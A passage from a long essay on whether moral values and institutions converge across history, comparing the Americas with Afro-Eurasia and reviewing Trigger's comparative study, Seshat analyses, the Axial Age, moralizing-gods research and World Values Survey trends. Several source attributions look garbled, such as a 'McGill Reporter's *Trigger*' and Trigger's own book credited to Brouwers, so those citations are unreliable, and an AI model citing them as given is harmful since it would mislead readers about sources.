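The two hemispheres also had many of the same institutions. Hereditary nobles lived off commoners in both. Aztec rulers took cloth, food and warriors' costumes from the towns they conquered, Inca rulers took mainly labour, and Afro-Eurasian rulers took all of these at one time or another.

Both sides had slavery, but not always in the same form. Many Aztec slaves had sold themselves in hard times or lost their freedom as a punishment. They could own property, and their children were normally free. In the system that Spain and Portugal were beginning to build across the Atlantic, slavery passed from mother to child. So some form of slavery looks close to inevitable in societies of this kind, but the hereditary plantation slavery that British abolitionists attacked does not.

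Human sacrifice is the practice that most shocked the Spanish. Archaeologists have found more than 600 skulls from a single rack near Tenochtitlan's main temple. But kings of the Shang dynasty in China had killed thousands of captives as offerings more than 2,500 years earlier, and rulers in early Egypt and Mesopotamia took attendants with them to the grave. By 1519 most of Afro-Eurasia had given up human sacrifice, though some West African kingdoms hadn't. The practice seems to have been common among early states in both regions, and the Americas may simply have been at an earlier stage, though it's also possible that they would have kept it.

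Ideas of duty could be very similar in the two hemispheres. In speeches that a Spanish friar recorded after the conquest, Aztec fathers tell their sons to eat moderately, speak calmly and avoid pride. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger mentions in McGill Reporter's *Trigger* (2003) that Egyptian books from around 2500 BCE gave ambitious men much the same advice about dining at a superior's house. The friar may have made the Aztecs sound more Christian than they were.

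Beliefs about the afterlife differed more. The Aztecs believed that a person's fate after death depended mainly on how they had died. Warriors killed in battle and women who died in childbirth accompanied the sun, while most other people made a long journey to a dark underworld. Christians and Egyptians expected to be judged on how they had lived. Mesopotamians expected a gloomy afterlife for nearly everyone.

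Even closely matching religious beliefs in the two hemispheres may not have arisen independently. In Aztec myth a dog helped the dead across a river, and dogs also guard the way to the underworld in Greek and Indian myth. Some folklorists think these all come from a story people told in northern Asia before any of them reached America. The first Americans couldn't have brought writing or cities with them, because nobody had either yet, but they could easily have brought beliefs. So similar religious ideas in the two hemispheres are weaker evidence of convergence than similar technologies.

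### Trigger's seven civilizations

The most careful comparison of this kind is by Trigger (2003), in *Understanding Early Civilizations*. He studied Egypt, Mesopotamia, Shang China and the Yoruba of West Africa on one side and the Aztecs, the Maya and the Inca on the other. He assumed that if societies had no historical connection, whatever they shared came either from ways of thinking common to all humans or from similar practical constraints. Differences, Trigger reasoned, showed where culture was free of those constraints. His main findings were:

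| | Much the same in all seven | Different from one to another |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A single king, social classes | How much power the king had |
| Economy | A small ruling group controlled the farm surplus | Farming methods, technologies, population density |
| Religion | Gods kept the world going and needed sacrifices | Myths, festivals and particular gods |
| Values | Inequality was normal, even within the family | What made a good life for an upper-class man |

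The similarities are specific. Of the seven civilizations, the Inca, Egypt and China were large territorial states, while the Aztecs, the Maya, Mesopotamia and the Yoruba were groups of small city-states, so both types occurred in both hemispheres. Trigger thought early civilizations inevitably produced monarchs, though Yoruba kings were sometimes little more than figureheads.

The uniformity of religion across early states surprised Bruce Trigger. Smith (2006), in *How Do Archaeologists Compare Early States?*, quotes his explanation that "[s]acrifice projected the taxation system into the cosmic realm." In this view, farmers fed the upper classes, who kept order, and together they fed the gods, who were believed to keep the universe running. If he is right, a basic moral idea about what people owe their rulers and gods followed fairly predictably from living in a state that taxed farmers.

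Ideals of personal success were much less predictable. Aztec nobles wanted to be great warriors and saw no greater glory than death in battle. Egyptian officials thought soldiers were crude, and admired men who got on with their superiors. The Yoruba admired successful politicians, who had often started out as shrewd traders. Trigger told the McGill Reporter that an Aztec nobleman and an Egyptian bureaucrat would probably have found each other "totally disgusting", although they could have exchanged advice on managing people. According to the book's jacket, as quoted on the blog Preserved Stories, such ideals often persisted even when material and political circumstances changed.

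This only partly supports MacAskill. Personal ideals varied, as he would expect, but the jacket also describes technologies and farming systems as "far more diverse than was expected", while the general view of the gods was the same everywhere. Someone who read only that summary might think technology was more contingent than morality.

Much of the diversity in farming doesn't show that technology is historically contingent, because it came from differences in land and climate. Egyptians farmed a flood plain and the Inca farmed mountainsides. If history started again in the same places, farmers would face the same conditions and would probably reach similar solutions. It's much harder to see how the landscape made Egyptians admire bureaucrats and Aztecs admire warriors, although rivalry between neighbouring city-states may have encouraged the Aztec ideal. Trigger's evidence therefore favours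 the view that personal ideals are more contingent than technology, but it doesn't favour the same view of political institutions.

Trigger's choice of cases also built in some of the similarities. He defined an early civilization as the earliest and simplest form of class-based society, so all his cases were bound to have social classes. Brouwers, in *Understanding Early Civilizations (2003)*, complains that Trigger rejects definitions based on checklists of traits and then uses something very like a checklist himself. *No True Scotland* points out that it is circular to say all civilizations converged on certain features if we count only societies with those features as civilizations. This problem doesn't affect the findings on religion or the two types of state, which weren't part of the definition. Smith, a specialist on the Aztecs, found remarkably few errors in what Trigger wrote about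 them.

### One dimension of complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) makes a much larger comparison using Seshat, a databank in which researchers record features of past societies century by century. The team divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralized states had appeared early, one where they had appeared late and one in between. They coded 51 variables for every society that had occupied these 30 areas, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900, which produced 414 cases. Shin and colleagues count only 285 distinct polities (independent political units) among them, since some appear in more than one century.

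Turchin and colleagues combined the 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measurements that varies most from case to case. The best sum captured 77.2% of the variation, compared with the ninth, or about 11%, it would have captured if the characteristics had been unrelated. If every pair of characteristics had the same correlation, r, the share would be (1 + 8r)/9, so 77.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74.

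The figure is impressive, but large societies could still differ from each other in many ways. Seshat's cases range from villages to empires, so it's not surprising that the large ones tend to have more officials, roads and writing. Similarly, if somebody measured the height, weight and shoe size of a crowd of children and adults, a single dimension of size would capture most of the variation, even though the adults differed in many ways.

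Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the same relationships held on different continents. For each region, they used cases from the rest of the world to work out how each characteristic depended on the others, then used those relationships to predict the region's characteristics. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, the highest of any region, and 0.74 for South America. But South America had only five cases, and its score for one characteristic was −24.57, far worse than guessing the average. The Inca may be the reason, because they ran a huge empire without money or conventional writing.

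The worldwide scores allow a rough comparison of institutions and technology. Government scored 0.53 and levels of hierarchy 0.60, while infrastructure scored 0.62 and writing and record-keeping 0.59. So political institutions were about as predictable as technologies, at least for someone who already knew a society's other characteristics. None of the nine characteristics measures what people considered right, so these data can't show whether slavery or human sacrifice was likely.

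Shin and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that, on average, societies first grew in size, then developed better writing, records and money, and then grew again. Most American societies in the sample never finished the first stage, and only the Inca clearly did. Shin and colleagues suspect this was because the Americas had so few animals that could carry people or heavy loads, which made it hard to hold a large state together. On this account, North Americans didn't develop writing because their societies hadn't grown to the size at which they would have needed it.

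The American evidence is thin, however. It covers six areas and leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, the most obvious comparisons with Afro-Eurasian societies. *The two types of society* (2020), another analysis of Seshat, sorted the cases into five clusters that formed two broad groups, one simpler and one more complex, with one cluster between them. Shin and colleagues found similar clumping and think it is probably a statistical artifact, caused by records that start at different times and levels of complexity. If so, the two groups are not evidence that societies are drawn toward one of two stable forms.

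### Neighbours who differed

Averages across continents can hide large differences between neighbours. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow collect cases in which people with similar technology organized their lives in very different ways. They argue that people in the past chose their political arrangements more freely than most accounts suggest.

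One of Graeber and Wengrow's best examples comes from the Pacific Coast of North America, where people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering. On the Northwest Coast, nobles held lavish feasts and raided other groups for slaves, who made up as much as a quarter of the population in some places. Farther south, in what is now northern California, most groups kept few slaves or none, and many admired hard work and thrift. Graeber and Wengrow think the people of each region defined themselves against the other, so Californians rejected slavery partly because they knew people who practised it.

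Another explanation is ecological. People on the Northwest Coast relied on salmon, which they had to catch and dry in a short season, while Californians relied more on acorns, which they could store quickly and process later. Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger (2013) pointed out that dried salmon is more tempting to steal, because most of the work is already done. The short season could also make captive workers more valuable. Graeber and Wengrow reply that food alone can't explain slavery, since the Northwest Coast had plenty of free commoners who could have done the work if the nobles had been able to force them.

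If Graeber and Wengrow are right, this is stronger evidence of moral contingency than anything in the comparison between hemispheres, because the two groups had similar tools and knew about each other. But their explanation makes the overall mix fairly predictable. If neighbours tend to define themselves against each other, a replay of history would probably again produce some peoples who kept slaves and some who refused, though not necessarily the same ones.

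Graeber and Wengrow's Mexican examples challenge Trigger's claim that early civilizations always had monarchs. Tlaxcala, a state that resisted the Aztecs and then allied with Cortés, had a governing council instead of a king. Cortés compared it to Venice and Genoa. Graeber and Wengrow describe it as a democracy, and note that men who wanted to join the council had to endure public insults and long fasts. Many historians see it as an oligarchy that noble families dominated. Either way, its people sacrificed captives much as the Aztecs did, so a different form of government didn't bring different views about killing prisoners.

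Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, had perhaps 100,000 people at its height. Its early rulers built giant pyramids and sacrificed around 200 people when they built one of the temples. Around 300 CE, somebody wrecked that temple, and the city's people turned to building some 2,000 solid apartment compounds, which housed most of the population. Graeber and Wengrow suggest that the residents had overthrown their rulers and chosen a more equal society. Sceptics point to Maya inscriptions about armed strangers who arrived at the city of Tikal in 378, apparently with the backing of a powerful ruler at Teotihuacan. Nobody has found a text from Teotihuacan that could settle the matter.

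The historian Walter Scheidel argued in 2022 that Graeber and Wengrow give too little weight to material conditions. Early societies may have experimented a good deal, but over several thousand years farming and dense settlement led to hierarchy in most of the world. This pattern allows for a few exceptions in each hemisphere. Cortés could compare Tlaxcala to Venice only because Europe also had a few republics among its many monarchies.

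### A history cut short

European conquest and disease destroyed most of the evidence needed for a longer comparison. Spanish priests burned Maya books, of which only four survive, and much of what we know about Aztec values comes from friars who wanted to convert the people they were describing. Our knowledge of customs is more vulnerable to such losses than our knowledge of technology, since archaeologists can date an irrigation canal without knowing what it meant to the people who built it.

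The people on both sides also had the same basic psychology. This is a problem for the argument that moral convergence is a sign of moral truth, since two groups of humans may agree only because they inherited the same instincts. It isn't a problem if the question is how human history would go if it started again, because the people in that history would be human too.

The separation between the hemispheres ended too soon to test MacAskill's main comparison. In 1492, neither hemisphere had a working steam engine or a movement to abolish slavery everywhere. Afro-Eurasia produced both within 300 years, but by then the Americas no longer had a separate history to compare.

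## The Axial Age and moralizing gods

Between about 800 and 200 BCE, Confucius taught in China, the Buddha in India, many of the Hebrew prophets in Israel and Judah, and Socrates and Plato in Greece. Persia's kings worshipped the god of Zoroaster, a prophet who may have lived much earlier. These teachers told people to control their desires and deal justly with others, and most of today's large religions descend from their teachings. In the 1940s the German philosopher Karl Jaspers named the period the Axial Age because he thought world history had turned on it. If separate societies did arrive at the same morality within a few centuries, this is the strongest historical case that values converge.

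Jaspers exaggerated how isolated the five regions were from one another. From the late sixth century BCE, the Persian Empire ruled Judea, the Greek cities on the coast of what is now Turkey, and the Indus valley. The Buddha lived farther east, but he adopted older Indian ideas about karma and rebirth. China had the least contact with the others. A cautious count gives three separate cases: China, India, and a western group of Greeks, Jews and Persians.

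The count affects how surprising the timing is. Suppose that n regions are each certain to have such a movement at some random point in a long period, and that w is the fraction of that period the Axial Age takes up. The chance that all the movements fall within a span of that length is

n·w^(n−1) − (n−1)·w^n

If each region's change came independently and at random within a 2,000-year period, the chance that all of them would fall within 600 years of each other is about 3% for five regions but 22% for three. Jaspers was also looking for parallels, since he wanted to show a divided postwar world that it had common roots. Later scholars have stretched the age back to 1400 BCE to include the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, or forward to 650 CE to include Muhammad. The coincidence needs less explaining when the boundaries are this flexible.

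### Wealth as a common cause

A common cause could have produced similar teachings even in regions without contact. In *Increased Affluence Explains the Emergence of Ascetic Wisdoms and Moralizing Religions*, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2015) proposed that the cause was wealth. They measured it by the energy a society captured per person in food, fuel and animal work, using estimates adapted from Morris, a co-author. They compared China, northern India and the eastern Mediterranean with regions for which they listed no such movements.

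Energy capture rose sharply in all three regions just before the new movements appeared, and it predicted their timing better than population or political complexity did. The movements appeared when energy capture reached roughly 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, about eight to ten times what a person eats. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* (2018) describes the proposed mechanism, in which people who feel secure stop grabbing what they can, invest in self-control and long-term cooperation, and are then drawn to doctrines that praise those habits.

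If this is right, values in the ancient world depended on wealth, much as Morris thinks they depend on energy in general, and any course of history that led to enough wealth would have produced movements like Buddhism and Stoicism. But three positive cases can't rule out many other explanations, because much besides energy was increasing in these regions, such as coinage, trade and literacy.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, add two more specific objections. The first is that Baumard and colleagues took their movements from a standard list and counted Egypt as a region without such a movement, although some two thousand years before the Axial Age, Egyptian religion was already centrally concerned with how people treated each other. The second is that when preindustrial societies grew richer, most of their members didn't, because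 population growth and landlords absorbed the surplus. Baumard and colleagues could answer that the new teachings began among elites, who did get richer. That would fit the Buddha, whom tradition describes as a prince, but it doesn't explain why poor people joined.

Studies of living people don't support the psychological mechanism either. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* tested it on 592 people in eight societies and found no reliable link between how secure they were and how moralistic they believed their gods to be. This is only weak evidence about the Buddha's contemporaries, since most people today inherited their religion rather than choosing it when they became comfortable. According to *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* (2023), Carlos Botero and colleagues found the opposite pattern across nearly 600 societies, with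 gods who enforced morality more common where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable.

### Twelve traits in ten regions

Daniel Mullins and colleagues (2018) asked whether there had been an Axial Age. They broke the idea into 12 traits, including moral norms backed by religion, rulers who did not claim to be gods, and laws that applied to everyone. They used the Seshat databank to look for each trait, century by century over five thousand years, in Jaspers's five regions and in Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan.

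All ten regions had such traits at some time, but often outside the period Jaspers proposed. Egypt had many of them long before 800 BCE. A Mesopotamian ritual text called the *Šurpu*, probably from the late second millennium BCE, already listed moral offences. Of Jaspers's five regions, only Greece lacked a fairly strong moralizing ideology before the period began.

The traits didn't appear together either. Japan adopted Buddhism by the sixth century CE but kept its divine rulers. Italy had legal limits on its rulers before Greek philosophy became popular there, and the later spread of Christianity coincided with more autocratic government. Some traits later disappeared. Even new teachings that stressed equality didn't give women equal rights.

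Mullins and colleagues concluded that there was no single Axial Age. This removes the coincidence in timing, but it doesn't count against convergence in general. Egypt's early moral religion is a better independent case than some of the ones Jaspers used, because the Egyptians of the third millennium BCE can't have learned anything from the Hebrew prophets. The stronger evidence against convergence is that moral religion didn't reliably bring limits on rulers or equal rights. Some of the measures were also very broad. As Mullins and colleagues admit, it is hard to imagine a society working without moral norms of some kind, so finding such norms everywhere is not very informative.

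### Watchful gods and large societies

Many researchers now study the narrower question of when people came to believe that gods, or impersonal forces such as karma, punish those who wrong others. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan has argued that such beliefs helped large societies to grow. According to Scientific American, the reasoning is that people in a village know each other and can hold one another to account, but a city depends on cooperation between strangers who may meet only once. If those strangers all think a god is watching, they are less likely to cheat.

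On this hypothesis, competition favours belief in moralizing gods for the same reason it favours better weapons. Groups that believe in such gods grow larger and displace groups that don't. The belief would then be no more contingent than most technologies.

The psychological evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In some experiments, people cooperate more after being reminded of religion, but reminders of secular morality may work just as well. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) looked at 15 societies and found no reliable overall relationship between believing that a god cares about morality and being generous to a distant stranger of the same faith.

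Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used historical data to test whether moralizing gods helped societies grow large, in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*). They combined Seshat's data on social complexity with four measures of whether supernatural beings enforced moral norms, according to UConn Today's *Big Gods Came After the Rise of Civilizations, Not Before, Study Finds*. In the 12 regions where they could make the comparison, social complexity grew faster before the first recorded moralizing gods than after. They concluded that these gods appeared only once a society had around a million people, too late to have helped it become large.

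### The missing records

In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021), Beheim, Atkinson, Norenzayan and colleagues found a serious problem in the analysis. The databank listed belief in moralizing gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations (61%). Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all of these as societies without such gods and hadn't mentioned this in their paper.

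Most of the unknown cases were small societies without writing, so the method tended to date a belief to the arrival of people who could write it down. In the data for Hawaii, moralizing gods appeared along with the first Europeans. Only one of the 12 regions, in China, had a recorded absence of moralizing gods before their first recorded presence, and historians dispute that case.

Beheim and colleagues showed how fragile the result was by moving each first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century, the smallest unit in the data. Social complexity then grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they left out the unknown cases and used the rest to estimate when the beliefs began, they got dates that were on average about 960 years before the first record.

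That estimate isn't reliable either. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between a case being unknown and Whitehouse and colleagues treating it as an absence, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known cases were recorded absences. A model fitted to about 300 societies with moralizing gods and a dozen without them will predict that early societies had them too. So although Beheim and colleagues showed that the data couldn't support the original conclusion, the data couldn't establish the opposite one either.

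Patrick Savage, one of the original authors, argued in an early reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019), that moralizing gods had often reached a region by conquest or by spreading from a complex society. Beheim and colleagues answered that their result also held in the six regions where this hadn't happened. Both sides therefore agreed that these gods came from elsewhere in many of the 12 regions. This matters more for contingency than the order of events does, because copied beliefs don't count as separate cases.

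Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the researchers' own reanalysis had weakened their conclusions, but the researchers said that two new analyses confirmed the main finding.

### The second attempt

For the new work, the team returned to the historical sources and separated cases where the evidence suggested an absence from cases where nobody could tell. *Big Gods did not drive the rise of big societies* reports that the new dataset covers 309 past societies. The published version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods and that the gods did not contribute to them.

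In the companion study, Turchin and colleagues used a finer measure. They asked seven yes-or-no questions about each religion, such as whether morality was its main concern, whether punishment was certain, and whether it applied to rulers. A religion with seven yes answers scored 1, and each no halved the score, so the minimum was about 0.008. Most religions scored either below 0.2 or above 0.8.

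In 19 regions, complexity rose past the level typical of a state with 200,000 people. The main increase in moralizing religion followed about 300 years later on average. To look for causes, Turchin and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

Y(t) = a + b·Y(t−1) + c·N(t−1) + h·L(t−1) + g·X(t−1) + error

Here Y(t) is the religion's score in a given century and Y(t−1) is its score a century earlier. N is the average score of other regions, with nearby ones counting more, and L is the corresponding average for societies with related languages. N and L are included because neighboring or related societies may not be independent cases. X stands for possible causes, such as cavalry. The full version allows for several causes and for nonlinear effects.

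The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, so 0.095 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause predicts a rise of 0.095 standard deviations in the outcome a century later.

| Possible cause | Effect on moralizing religion | Effect on social complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalry | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Agricultural productivity | 0.095, weaker at high levels | 0.049 |
| Military technology | 0.052 | 0.065 |
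| Social complexity | Not in the best model | – |
| Moralizing religion | – | −0.038, not significant |

Turchin and colleagues conclude that neither social complexity nor moralizing religion caused the other. Both grew out of productive farming and war between states. Nomads on the steppe north of the Black Sea learned to fight effectively on horseback around 1000 BCE. Farming states then had to become larger and more united to avoid defeat, and moralizing religion may have helped to unite them.

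Buddhism, Christianity and Islam spread between societies, often over distances much longer than the thousand kilometres or so at which N fades. Yet the best-fitting version of the equation contains neither N nor L, as if religions hardly ever spread between neighbours or related peoples. Cavalry spread across the same connected part of the world, so it may partly be a proxy for contact with other societies. If so, the equation attributes to a common cause what societies copied from one another. Turchin and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something else correlated with their measures of war.

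Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, argue that the question is unresolved, and criticize every stage of the work from coding to modelling. They object, among other things, that the team merely relabelled missing data as "inferred absent". In their reply, *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) point to more than 400 pages of published notes that justify their decisions. For the area around Paris, for example, they infer that morality was not religion's main concern at any time from 3200 to 27 BCE, because it wasn't in any known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe. But they also infer that people there believed in some punishment for oath-breakers, because Indo-European peoples widely shared such oaths.

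These guesses are reasonable, and much better than assuming a belief was absent because there is no record of it. But they concern three thousand years of unwritten belief, so the 300-year gap is less certain than the statistics make it look.

### How often such beliefs began

In the same reply, Turchin and colleagues give the most useful figures for judging contingency. They distinguish religions that developed within one culture from those, like Christianity, that began with a founder or a revelation. Their experts reached a conclusion about 27 religions of the first kind.

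| Supernatural punishment for wronging people | Number of local religions |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Limited | 16 |
| High | 2 |

Two-thirds of these religions had some idea that wrongdoing brings supernatural punishment, including those of small societies in Iceland, Borneo and Siberia. An idea this common would very probably reappear if history started over. Religions that were mainly about morality were much rarer. Turchin and colleagues give ancient Egypt and the Pacific island people of Chuuk as examples. Elsewhere, such religions usually spread from a small number of founders.

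The historian Alan Strathern, in a comment on the work of Turchin and colleagues, suggests that moralizing religions spread so well because a religion that promises salvation after death can survive any defeat, whereas a god who promises good harvests loses credibility when the harvest fails. He thinks that once such religions exist, they are almost certain to win eventually, and that social complexity may matter mainly for the few cases in which they first arise. Turchin and colleagues likewise found that moralizing religions rarely declined and often outlasted the states that had adopted them.

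If Strathern is right, these religions spread as reliably as useful machines, partly because nobody can see a promise of salvation fail. Farmers, by contrast, adopt a plough because they can see it work. This kind of competition would make it likely that some salvation religion wins, but would do little to ensure that its moral teaching was good.

### Family trees of languages

The beliefs of people's descendants can sometimes show what those people believed before they had writing. Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) studied 96 Austronesian cultures, which are spread over islands from Madagascar to Easter Island. Their languages all descend from a common ancestor, and linguists have worked out a family tree with approximate dates. *Pulotu* (2015), which describes the database behind the study, explains how researchers can use such a tree to infer what earlier cultures were like.

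The method compares two accounts of how a belief and political complexity changed along the branches. In the first, the two appear and disappear independently. In the second, a culture's chance of gaining one depends on whether it already has the other. Islands that inherited both from the same ancestor count roughly as one case, whereas an ordinary correlation would count them separately.

Six of the 96 cultures had moralizing high gods, meaning powerful creators who punish immoral behaviour. Thirty-seven had a broader belief in supernatural punishment, for example by ancestors. Twenty-two of the 96 were politically complex. Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* reports that the broader belief tended to come before political complexity, but moralizing high gods came after it.

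The first half of this finding supports a modest version of Norenzayan's hypothesis. It conflicts with Turchin and colleagues, who found that even the earliest trace of supernatural punishment did not predict growth in complexity. Both studies may be right if such beliefs help villages unite under a chief but don't help chiefdoms become empires. The second half of the finding rests on only six cultures, and Watts and colleagues themselves thought high gods had spread through contact between complex societies.

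A family tree of societies is a poor guide to the history of beliefs that people often borrow. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (2016) found that high gods fitted the family tree of hunter-gatherer societies worse than almost any other trait it examined, although it cites another study in which they changed slowly among Austronesian and Bantu peoples. Archaeologists can check the political part of the reconstruction, but excavation cannot confirm that the ancestors of most Pacific islanders feared spirits who punished thieves. According to *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, researchers used the method to infer that these ancestors lived in small local communities, and excavations have found only small settlements from that time.

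### The Aztecs and the Inca

The American empires are a good test because no Old World religion had reached them. Both were far above the size at which Norenzayan's hypothesis predicts moralizing gods. Turchin and colleagues sampled seven American religions. Their experts judged that supernatural punishment for wronging people was minimal or absent in five, and disagreed about the other two, including the Aztecs'.

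Their disagreement is understandable. In the accounts that Spanish friars collected, the Aztec god Tezcatlipoca could see into people's hearts and ruin those who offended him, and people could confess sexual offences to a priest of the goddess Tlazolteotl. Yet how Aztecs lived had little effect on their afterlife, and the public religion was mostly about feeding the gods.

Spanish writers described something closer to Christian belief among the Inca. People confessed murder and theft to priests, and thought that hidden offences caused illness. After death, the virtuous joined the Sun, while wrongdoers went to a cold place under the earth where they had only stones to eat. Nobles joined the Sun however they had behaved, so a large exception was made to the moral rule. Most of the writers were priests, who may have read the Christian hell into a story that was originally about something else.

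The Americas therefore seem to have had the common, limited kind of belief but not a religion that was mainly about morality. This fits the theory about cavalry slightly better than Norenzayan's, since American states were large and often at war but had no horses. This isn't a strong test, because the Americas also lacked iron and contact with Eurasia, and any of these differences could be the reason.

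If cavalry was decisive in the rise of moral religion, that rise was less inevitable than a theory of common causes suggests. Cavalry required horses, which died out in the Americas but survived on the steppe, possibly because of what hunters did. Moral religion could therefore have followed predictably from cavalry and still have been contingent, because cavalry depended on the survival of horses.

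### Agreement on how much

Suppose that richer farming, bigger wars or both would nearly always have produced moral religions. How much that takes away from MacAskill's position depends on how far the teachings agreed. Some of the best-known ones from the Axial Age differed on basic matters:

| Tradition | What a good person does | What happens to wrongdoers |
|---|---|---|
| Confucianism | Fulfils duties to family and ruler | Little clear sign of supernatural punishment |
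| Buddhism | Gives up craving, ideally by leaving home | Karma brings a worse rebirth |
| Judaism | Keeps God's law | God punishes them, at first mainly in this life |
| Zoroastrianism | Sides with truth against falsehood | They face judgment after death |
| Stoicism | Lives according to reason | Stoics disagreed about divine punishment |

All five taught self-discipline and honesty. But Confucius considered duty to one's parents the root of goodness, while according to tradition the Buddha left his parents, wife and newborn son to seek enlightenment. Jains and many Buddhists thought it wrong to kill animals, while Jewish priests sacrificed them every day. All these traditions coexisted with slavery for many centuries.

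This convergence is more in form than in content. MacAskill's suggestion that an Indian industrial revolution might have spared the world factory farming depends on differences in content. Even if some religion of self-discipline was certain to spread, people's views about animals, families and slaves could still have been very different, depending on which one spread. MacAskill can therefore accept a common cause and keep his claim that Confucius, Jesus and Mohammed made an enormous difference.

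He would find it harder to maintain the asymmetry. If "some religion that punishes wrongdoing" is too broad to count as moral convergence, "some way of fighting from horseback" is too broad to count as technological convergence. At that level, belief in supernatural punishment arose many times, on islands and continents that had no contact with one another, whereas effective cavalry seems to have spread from one part of the steppe.

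## What surveys and natural experiments show about values

Baumard's idea that wealth changes what people value is easier to test on people alive today than on people who lived in the Buddha's time. The World Values Survey has run seven rounds since 1981, asking people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and sex. A few counterexamples can't rule out a general tendency, so wealth could still have this effect despite Brown's objection that rich societies had so often kept slaves.

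### Modernization theory

Ronald Inglehart, the American political scientist who led the survey for many years, thought that people who grow up secure take survival for granted and care more about freedom. He tried to summarize national differences in values with a few dimensions. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions. Researchers found the same two when they repeated the analysis with 23 more countries.

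The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Cultural values and digital gap*, societies near the traditional end emphasize religion, family, homeland and parenthood, and tend to oppose abortion and divorce. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to distrust outsiders, while people at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, political participation and choosing how to live. In Inglehart's account, industrialization mainly moves societies along the first dimension, and the later growth of service and knowledge work moves them along the second.

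Inglehart and Wayne Baker tested this in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), using surveys of 65 societies containing three-quarters of the world's population. Richer societies were further along both dimensions, as the theory predicts. But historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist countries still differed from each other after Inglehart and Baker controlled for wealth. These differences seem to lie between nations rather than between churches, since German Catholics had more in common with German Protestants than with Catholics in other countries.

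So development may make the direction of change predictable without making countries alike. The remaining differences look fairly contingent, because a single ruler's decision or the outcome of a war often determined whether a country became Protestant or communist.

Christian Welzel, who worked closely with Inglehart, focused on what he called emancipative values, which put people's freedom to run their own lives above obedience to the group. *Cultures and Persons* reports that he found these values rising in almost every country, fastest in knowledge economies. *Emancipating Sexuality* found the rise continuing in surveys from 2011 to 2014. American opinion on same-sex marriage has since shown, however, that such gains can partly reverse even as a country gets richer.

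Welzel also found that increases in a country's wealth predicted more emancipative values, and vice versa. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that wealth determines values, because some of it may reflect the effect of values on wealth. Many countries had no early surveys, so Welzel estimated their earlier values by extending later trends backward, which assumes that change had been steady.

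### Forty years of divergence

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' values have become less alike, which we might not expect if every country were moving in the same direction. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the survey more than once between 1981 and 2022, and concentrated on 40 questions asked in every round.

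They scaled the answers to each question from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country. Their first measure was the standard deviation of these averages, which shows how much countries differed on a question. It tended to rise over time for 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increases were in questions about individual freedom. Between the first round and the last, the standard deviation grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

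The second measure, the distance between each country's average and the median country's, grew by only about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Countries therefore moved apart a great deal on a few questions and hardly at all on most. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of the last three decades, the distance grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but not significantly after that.

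Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while average answers in Asia and Africa changed little. But some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Wealth still predicted values better than anything else Jackson and Medvedev tried. In the latest round, the standardized association between similar incomes and similar values was 0.59, compared with 0.35 for geographic proximity and 0.15 for similar religions. But the association with proximity had risen from only 0.13 in the third round, as neighbouring countries' values became more alike while values diverged worldwide.

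This is evidence against the simplest version of modernization theory, in which all countries should already be converging. It is weaker evidence against a version in which some countries start later. In the invented example below, support for some freedom follows the same S-shaped path in two countries, but the second is 30 years behind.

| Year | First country | Second country | Gap in points |
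|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| 40 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 55 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 70 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 90 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

A survey of these countries that covered only years 20 to 55 would show a dramatic divergence, although the two would eventually converge. The recent slowdown could mean the real gap is near its peak, or that it has settled at a permanent level. Forty years of data can't separate timing contingency from outcome contingency here.

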